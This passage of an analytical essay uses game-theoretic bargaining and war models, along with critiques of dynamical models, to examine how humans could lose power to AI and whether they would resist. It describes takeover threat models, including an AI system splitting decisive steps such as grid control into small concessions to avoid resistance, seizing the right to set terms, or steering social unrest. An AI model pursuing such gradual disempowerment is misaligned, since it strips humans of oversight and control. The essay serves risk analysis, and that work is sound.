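The declining side now prefers to fight only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 39%. If it expects a fall to 50%, it will stay at peace if it can make the offers itself, but fight if its rival will dictate terms. People might therefore accept a larger loss of power if they kept the right to make the proposals that AI systems accept or reject. But a stronger AI might take this right as well.

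People who expect to lose power could also try to protect their policies in advance. Powell describes work by Rui de Figueiredo on political parties that can make their policies hard to repeal, but only by making them rigid. A party that rarely holds office does this at the first opportunity, while one that will usually be in power has little need to. Humans who expected AI to overtake them might similarly entrench rules they would otherwise prefer to keep flexible.

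### Why a slow decline may meet no resistance

In Fearon's version of the example, a sudden fall in one side's chance of winning from 70% to 60% leads to war. But if that chance falls by 5 percentage points each period, the declining side never fights, and after 14 periods it has no chance at all. It also accepts larger falls as it gets weaker, up to about 6 points in one period when its chance is 70% and about 11 points when it is 30%.

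To keep this peace, the rising side has to give the declining side a share of output. If the declining side's chance of winning is p now and will be 5 percentage points lower next period, the smallest share that keeps it from fighting is 8p − 7.2(p − 0.05).

| Declining side's chance of winning | Share of output if the chance is steady | Share if the chance falls by 5 points a period |
|---|---|---|
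| 70% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 40% | 76% |
| 30% | 24% | 60% |
| 5% | 4% | 40% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

While the declining side is losing power, it receives more than it would if its power were steady, because the rising side has to compensate it for a worse future. It still gets 40% of output when its chance of winning is only 5%, and then gets nothing in the next period. If AI systems behaved like the rising side, people would get almost no warning from their incomes. AI systems that cared about people might keep paying them.

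Sometimes the two sides bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as territory. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The stronger side makes a series of demands, and the weaker side is just willing to accept each one, even though each concession leads to further demands.

Fighting can start when one concession changes the balance of power abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys 20% of output, a concession has to shift the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Automating one more call centre wouldn't cause such a large shift, but handing over the last manual controls on a power grid might. A company or an AI system that wanted to avoid resistance would therefore try to split such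 a step into smaller ones.

However, *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on models of war, finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war. In Powell's version of the example, suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 50.5%, then to 31%, and stay there. Neither fall is large enough to cause a war by itself. But if the declining side foresees both falls, it values peace at no more than 5.53 and fighting now at 5.6, so it fights. It would stay at peace if it looked only one period ahead.

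### First strikes and reassurance

Striking first can be an advantage even when neither side is declining. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the loser doesn't survive to the next one. In Powell's model, if war destroys 20% of output, no peace is stable once a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does.

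An emergency plan for shutting down AI that works only by surprise gives people a return path, but it also gives both sides a reason to move first. A shutdown system that still works after an attack is better because people can wait before using it.

Powell also shows that having to keep guarding against an opponent can make fighting more attractive. Suppose humans hold 70% of output but must spend part of it on guarding against AI for as long as both sides remain. Peace is then worth 7 to them, minus the total they spend on guarding. If guarding takes more than 14% of output each period, peace is worth less than the 5.6 they could get by fighting.

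Governments may apply this reasoning to each other before AI systems have any power of their own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A country that expects AI to give its rival overwhelming power next year has a reason to attack the rival's data centres this year.

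The political scientist Philipp Fuerst thinks people generally overrate this danger. Rising states have strong reasons to convince declining ones that no serious shift in power is coming, and in his model such reassurance is common and effective. Fearon also notes that a rising state may limit its own strength to avoid an attack, and that states in the classical European balance of power sometimes let rivals make compensating gains.

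AI developers could do something similar by capping the computing power that AI systems control. Announcing good intentions would achieve little. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making a statement, it will make whichever statement serves it best, so its rival learns nothing from it. A cap is more convincing because an AI system or a company that planned to dominate would find it harder to accept. The cap reassures people only while it lasts and only if they can check that it is being followed.

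### Refusing a change because of what follows

Foresight can also prevent conflict by stopping people from taking a risky step. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) studies societies in which each decision also determines who will make the next one. In one example, an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy would be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

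The absolute monarchy survives because the alternative the elite prefers wouldn't last. A mixed state between humans and AI might survive for the same reason. Suppose people get 5 points a year from the present mixed state and would get 8 if they automated more ministries. The new arrangement would last n years and then turn into AI dominance, which is worth 1 point a year to them. If people value each year at δ times the year before, they refuse the change when:

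δⁿ > 3/7

With δ = 0.9, they refuse the new arrangement if it would last eight years or less. A government that looks only a few years ahead, with δ = 0.7, accepts an arrangement that would last just three years.

A safety measure can therefore make AI dominance more likely. If engineers make the more automated arrangement last 20 years instead of five, people with δ = 0.9 accept it. They gain by their own reckoning, but they leave a mixed state that would have lasted and enter one that ends in AI dominance.

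This kind of protection can fail when people disagree. Suppose nobody knows the yearly chance that the new arrangement would turn into AI dominance. With δ = 0.9, people should refuse the change if they think this chance is above about 8%. If 60% of a parliament puts it at 5% and the other 40% puts it at 20%, a majority votes for the change, even though the average estimate is 11%. The protection would hold if the change needed a two-thirds majority.

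Competition is probably a greater threat. Suppose two countries must each decide once, simultaneously, whether to automate. A country that automates gets 8 points a year. If only one automates, the other falls behind and gets 3. If either automates, both end up under AI dominance after five years. If both refuse, each gets 5 points a year forever, which is worth 50. Automating is worth about 39, so neither country wants to automate if it expects the other to refuse. But refusing while the other automates is worth only 18. Each country therefore automates if it thinks there is more than a 36% chance that the other will, even though both know that this leads to AI dominance.

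Looking ahead can protect a mixed state when the people who can block a change agree on its consequences, care about them and don't fear that a rival will go ahead anyway. A veto shared by several countries would help reduce that fear, but they would have to agree to it before competition became intense.

### Rights for AI as a way to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) apply game theory directly to humans and AI. They consider an AGI with goals that conflict with human goals and enough strength to threaten humanity, but no certainty of winning. Each side can hold back or attack, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other. The payoffs are illustrative.

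| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, an attack yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think it is the default outcome.

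Their remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small deals that benefit both, and over time these would be worth far more than anything either side could win by fighting.

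If trade adds 3,000 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 6,000, more than a successful attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so both peace and war are equilibria. Each side holds back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If trade adds only 1,500, attacking is always better, as it was without trade.

The main objection is that AI systems may stop needing anything people can sell. Salib answers that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a task. An AI might be better than people at both research and maintenance, but if its chips are scarce, it may use them for research and pay people to maintain its servers.

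People can have a comparative advantage in some work and still earn too little from trade to live on. Suppose a maintenance job takes an AI one hour of chip time or a person ten hours. If an hour of chip time is worth 100 points in research, the AI will pay up to 10 points per hour of human work. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour is worth only 15 points, it will pay at most 1.5, which is too little for someone who needs 2 points an hour to buy food. Trade then no longer gives AI a strong reason to keep the peace, either. Salib and Goldstein accept that there are no guarantees, but they expect useful trade to last much longer than most people assume.

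Foresight makes the objection more serious. If both sides expect the gains from trade to disappear in ten years, people may act while they can still win, as in Fearon's model. Property rights could also speed up the shift in power, because an AI system could use its earnings to buy computing power and influence. Salib argues that people could be very rich even with a small share of a vast economy, but this argument concerns their welfare rather than their control.

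Economic rights therefore seem more useful for getting through a period when each side could seriously harm the other than for sustaining a mixed state permanently. They might also allow time to build something more durable.

### Would people resist a gradual loss?

Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out public resistance, and he gives past and recent examples of it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

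He also expects responses to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers, while the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. If some countries kept much more human control than others, a single worldwide slide away from it would be less likely, and those countries might help the others recover it.

These are good reasons to doubt any forecast in which people lose power smoothly and nobody objects, but they don't show that objecting would work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that governments can strengthen the existing order by suppressing an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a potential revolution. Strikes also give people much less leverage if AI can do their work.

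Some people may also side with AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", companies and workers whose incomes depend on AI. People who grow attached to AI could join it. He describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't speak. People who regard AI systems as friends or carers may fiercely oppose proposals to shut them down. Jedlička also grants that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social unrest and steer it.

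As the worked example of a slow decline suggests, people who see exactly where a trend leads may still never reach a point where fighting back is worth what they would lose by it. Social movements don't always calculate like this, and anger may lead people to resist when the model predicts that they would give in. Jedlička thinks a gradual loss of power could continue for a long time before a sudden eruption interrupted it. Whether the eruption restored human power would depend on what means people still had of reversing the loss.

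Events in 2026 give some evidence of how much people act on forecasts. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly responses to specific incidents. Amodei's proposed waiting period is more forward-looking, because it concerns what a new model might do to its successors. It would apply to every company, which fits the example of the two countries, because a company that sees the danger clearly may still be willing to slow down only if it expects its competitors to do the same.

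## Checking how far a model's conclusion follows from its assumptions

Assuming that humans in the contest model look ahead moves the basin boundary from 56% to 44%, with no change in the evidence about humans or AI. Other modelling choices can matter as much, and some determine the conclusion before any data are considered. Readers can check several of these choices by hand from the equations. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not estimates.

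### When the form of the equation fixes the answer

Many models of shares multiply the rate of change by x(1 − x). This conveniently keeps x between 0 and 1. It also makes the rate zero at both ends, so x = 0 and x = 1 are resting points whatever else the equation contains. Suppose AI's advantage pulls the human share down like this, with time in years:

rate of change of x = −0.05 x(1 − x)

In this equation, power grows only from existing power, so humans with no power can never regain any. The modeller may not have meant to claim this.

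Suppose elections, court rulings and AI failures return 0.2% of AI's share to humans each year, which adds 0.002(1 − x) to the rate of change of the human share, x. The human share then rises from zero and settles at 4%, so total AI dominance is no longer a resting point. Full human control remains one, but not if humans also lose 0.2% of their own share each year through accidents. In that case, the only resting point is a human share of about 3.8%.

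A human share of 4% is still tiny. For the share to settle at 20%, humans would have to regain 1% of AI's share each year. The size of this inflow therefore matters, and a modeller who writes only x(1 − x) has set it to zero without giving a reason.

In Park and colleagues' skill model, the equation for reliance contains the factor r(1 − r), so full reliance is a resting point regardless of the data. The relearning floor doesn't change this, because people learn nothing while they delegate everything. If people instead take back 2% of delegated tasks at every step, then with the baseline rates and k = 0.9, reliance settles at 98% and skill at 0.04%. Full reliance is no longer a resting point, but people still lose almost all their skill, so that conclusion doesn't depend on this form of the equation.

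An equation can also lack a threshold that its authors report. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model human thinking ability H, the quality of shared data, and the capability of AI models trained on that data. Reliance on AI, u, is a number that the modeller chooses. The equation for H is:

rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − b u H + r_H

Here a is the rate of learning, b is the rate of decay, and r_H is a constant inflow from education. At full reliance, H settles at r_H / b, which is positive unless r_H is zero.

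Wu and colleagues report that the good equilibrium loses its stability at a critical level of reliance, but this does not follow from their equations. For any fixed level of reliance u, the three equations are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable whenever u is above zero. They place the threshold where the curve of data quality against reliance is steepest. In the printed equations, that curve is a constant plus a multiple of 1/u, so it is steepest at the lowest reliance plotted, and the threshold would move if the graph started at a different value.

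Every curve that isn't straight has a steepest part, so steepness is poor evidence of a boundary. Running the model from different starting points with the same settings is a better test. Park and colleagues did this, and their equations have two basins, though the real world may not.

### When stability is an assumption

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* has the opposite fault. It proves that humans and AI reach one stable coexistence from every starting point by assuming that society always changes in ways that raise a particular score. That score rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict.

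The proof requires the score to be strictly concave, which makes the landscape a single rounded hill. A straight line between any two points on the surface passes beneath it, so there can be no second summit, and anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the same top from any starting point. The theorem is correct, but assuming a single hill already assumes most of the conclusion. The landscape has this shape if self-limitation, governance and the penalties for conflict together outweigh mutual benefit in every direction. The paper doesn't measure how strong any of these effects are in a real society.

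The paper's definition of "coexistence" is also broader than the word suggests, because any resting point counts as a coexistence equilibrium. Suppose AI gets 1 unit of outside support and humans get none, and each side also gains a tenth of the other's level. AI then settles at 1.01 and humans at 0.10. This point is the unique maximum of a strictly concave function, so it qualifies as stable coexistence under the theorem.

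The paper's own simulation shows that the assumption matters. The simulated society has three basins, as the grid of starting points showed, and one of them is AI domination. The theorem assumes a single hill, which can't have three basins, so it doesn't apply to that society. The paper acknowledges that its theorems give only sufficient conditions and that domination and lock-in are likely where those conditions fail.

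The simulation is more informative than the theorem because it can produce bad outcomes. Its coexistence index falls from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance, and to 0.352 with too much. In the theorem, extra governance can only make the stability condition easier to meet. It may also make the stable state worse, which the theorem does not show.

A reader should also ask why society would move toward outcomes that are better for both sides. Two sides that each pursue their own goals can both end up worse off, as in Salib and Goldstein's game, where both attack although both would gain from peace.

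### Looking for a boundary nobody has crossed

A model can fit past data well even if the data don't test its boundary. When Park and colleagues fitted their model to PISA school results, they took reliance from figures on internet use and did not let it respond to skill. But the model's two basins come from reliance responding to skill. When reliance is set from outside the model, the skill equation has a single resting point, so even a perfect fit couldn't confirm the boundary between the basins. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not their thresholds, and call the critical threshold a hypothesis.

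There may be some warning before a system reaches a boundary. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew attention to "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state weakens. On the marble's track, the dip becomes shallower as the hump gets closer, so the marble takes longer to roll back. The effects of disturbances then accumulate, so each year looks more like the year before and the swings get wider.

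The contest model, whose mixed state weakens as m approaches 1, shows the size of the effect. The figures in the table are for one random shock per period, with the human share measured in log-odds.

| Decisiveness m | Periods to recover from half of a loss | Correlation between one period and the next | Typical swing, as a multiple of the typical shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
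| 0.8 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 7.1 |

These signals can give false alarms. Wider swings may only mean the shocks have grown. Recovery can also slow for a harmless reason. Suppose m is 0.8 and a new law lets the two sides contest only a tenth of all resources each period. The correlation rises from 0.80 to about 0.98, but the resting point hasn't moved and is still stable.

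A rise in the correlation is hard to detect in short records. With 20 yearly observations before a change and 20 after it, a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is about as large as its standard error. Researchers would need roughly 80 years on each side for the rise to be twice its standard error. A large shock can also push a system across the boundary with no slowing down beforehand.

Ecologists have far more data than anyone studying AI, and they still have trouble finding thresholds. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses covering 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure grew. If many ecosystems had crossed a threshold, the responses should also have become much more varied above a certain pressure, but only three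 of the 36 fitted that pattern. The responses did not split into two separate groups in any of the 36.

Hillebrand and colleagues then created artificial data with thresholds built in, and found that moderate random variation was enough to hide them. Their result therefore shows that thresholds usually can't be detected in pooled data, not that they are rare.

Other ecologists replied that many individual ecosystems have well-documented thresholds, and that pooling the data hides them because each lies at a different level. They added that people manage a resource more carefully when they know a threshold may exist, even if they don't know where. Hillebrand and colleagues answered that a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish, so nobody knows what proportion of ecosystems the documented cases represent. They also warned that limits tend to become targets, as when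 officials set fishing quotas at the top of the recommended range, and that people watching for a sudden collapse miss slow damage.

The length of the record matters too. *Special feature*, which introduces a set of papers on long-term ecological records, reports several past reorganisations of ecosystems visible in sediments. Experiments lasting a few years could easily miss such changes.

Human power as a whole is harder to study than lakes or forests, because there is only one world and it has never been through a transition to AI dominance. Professions offer more cases. For example, researchers could withdraw AI from one hospital department for several months and see whether the doctors' unaided skill returns. If it did not, that would be direct evidence of a trap in that department, though it would reveal little about control of an army.

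Hillebrand's warning about slow damage also applies here. A government that waits for proof of a threshold before acting may ignore a steady loss of human power that never crosses one.

### What the inputs measure

A model with sound equations can still give wrong answers if its inputs measure the wrong thing. Park and colleagues' model has a critical AI capability of about 0.85, and they put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 by averaging four tests. If that average measures the capability in the model, AI passed the critical level more than three years ago.

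The average depends heavily on which tests go into it. GPT-4 scores 0.96 for general knowledge, 0.67 for coding, 1.00 for medicine and 0.83 for law. Without the medical test its average is 0.82, and without the coding test it is 0.93. Park and colleagues also report that a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce the average to 0.83. The threshold also varies, from about 0.82 to 0.92, as they change their model's other settings.

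Each ratio is also capped at 1, so an AI that scored 100% on a test where experts score 87% would get 1.00, not 1.15. The measure can therefore show that AI has caught up with experts on an exam but not that it has overtaken them, and it registers hardly any progress once AI has caught up.

Exams also don't measure how much of a job AI can take over. By Park and colleagues' own account, capability alone doesn't determine the outcome. A pocket calculator is almost perfect at arithmetic but hasn't destroyed mathematical skill in general, which they attribute to its narrow scope. They put that scope at 1% of cognitive tasks, compared with 70% for AI in their main simulations.

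People can check a claim like this because it gives a date. The model's baseline forgetting rate is 3% a step. The endoscopists' rate was 2% a week, so a step lasts about a week and a half for them, if learning speeds up or slows down in proportion. Park and colleagues give k = 0.94 for GPT-4o in May 2024. With that value in their equations, a group that starts with skill 0.8 and reliance 0.1 loses half its skill in about 40 steps, or 60 weeks. At the pilots' forgetting rate, the same fall would take 50 years.

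If the claim were right, doctors who were free to delegate to AI should have lost about half their unaided skill by the second half of 2025. A loss that large would be hard to miss in exams taken without AI, or in hospitals during computer failures. The PISA series can't be used to test this because it ends in 2022, before GPT-4 came out. Adenoma detection fell, as the claim predicts, but after only 12 weeks the drop could be either the start of a collapse or a modest loss that levels off.

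If later records show that doctors have kept their skills, the threshold might be higher than 0.85, exam scores might overstate what AI can do on a ward, or hospitals might limit how much doctors can delegate. Each explanation would change the forecast for other professions differently.

### Which conclusions survive a change of settings

Modellers hold many things constant to keep a model manageable. A reader can change these one at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

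The result also depends on how many actors the modeller counts as separate, which is easy to overlook. In the contest model with m = 0.8 and a 5% AI edge, the human share settles at 44% when one human side competes with one AI side. If nine separate AI systems compete with a single human side, the mixed state is still stable, but the human share settles at 8%. If humans also split into nine equal groups, their combined share returns to 44%. This happens because, when decisiveness (m) is below 1, several small contestants together win more than one large contestant with the same total resources.

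The time scale matters just as much. With m = 1.2, humans who start at 55% fall to 20% after 20 periods. That is less than two years if a period is a month, and two centuries if it is a decade. The equations don't set the length of a period, so a modeller who calls the balance fragile has to state it.

The table applies such changes to conclusions from several models.

| Conclusion | Change | Does it survive? |
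|---|---|---|
| Contest model, m = 0.8: a mixed state is stable | Nine AI systems instead of one | Yes, but the human share falls from 44% to 8% |
| Contest model, m = 1.2: humans lose from below 56% | Humans look ahead and make an effort | No, the boundary moves to 44% |
| Skill model: there are two basins when k is below 1 | Any positive rates of learning, forgetting and adoption | Yes |
| Skill model: skill collapses near k = 0.85 | One average person who starts close to full skill | No, the collapse comes near k = 1 |
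| EleutherAI: the uncooperative share levels off near 25% | Leakage of about 8% instead of 6.2% | No, the plateau disappears |

Conclusions about a system's general shape, such as the number of basins, hold up better here than those that specify a level. But this is a small selection, and the shape can change too, as it does for EleutherAI's plateau.

Changing one setting at a time can still miss combinations of changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. An effect can also reverse as a setting increases. In the coexistence simulations, increasing the benefit that AI gets from humans helps at first, but beyond a certain point AI domination rises. A modeller who tested only a small increase would draw the wrong conclusion about a large one.

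### What to ask for

Before accepting that a state is absorbing, a reader should ask for:

- the part of the equations that keeps the system there, and what happens when a small inflow is added
- the ways back that the model leaves out, with a reason for leaving out each one
- the expected time to recover, in years, calculated from the full equations

Before accepting that a mixed state is fragile, a reader should ask for:

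- runs with identical settings that start in different places and end in different places
- evidence from a real case that crossed the boundary, or a plain statement that there is none
- inputs measured on the work that people actually hand over, and a dated prediction that could turn out wrong
- the range of settings and the number of actors for which the conclusion holds
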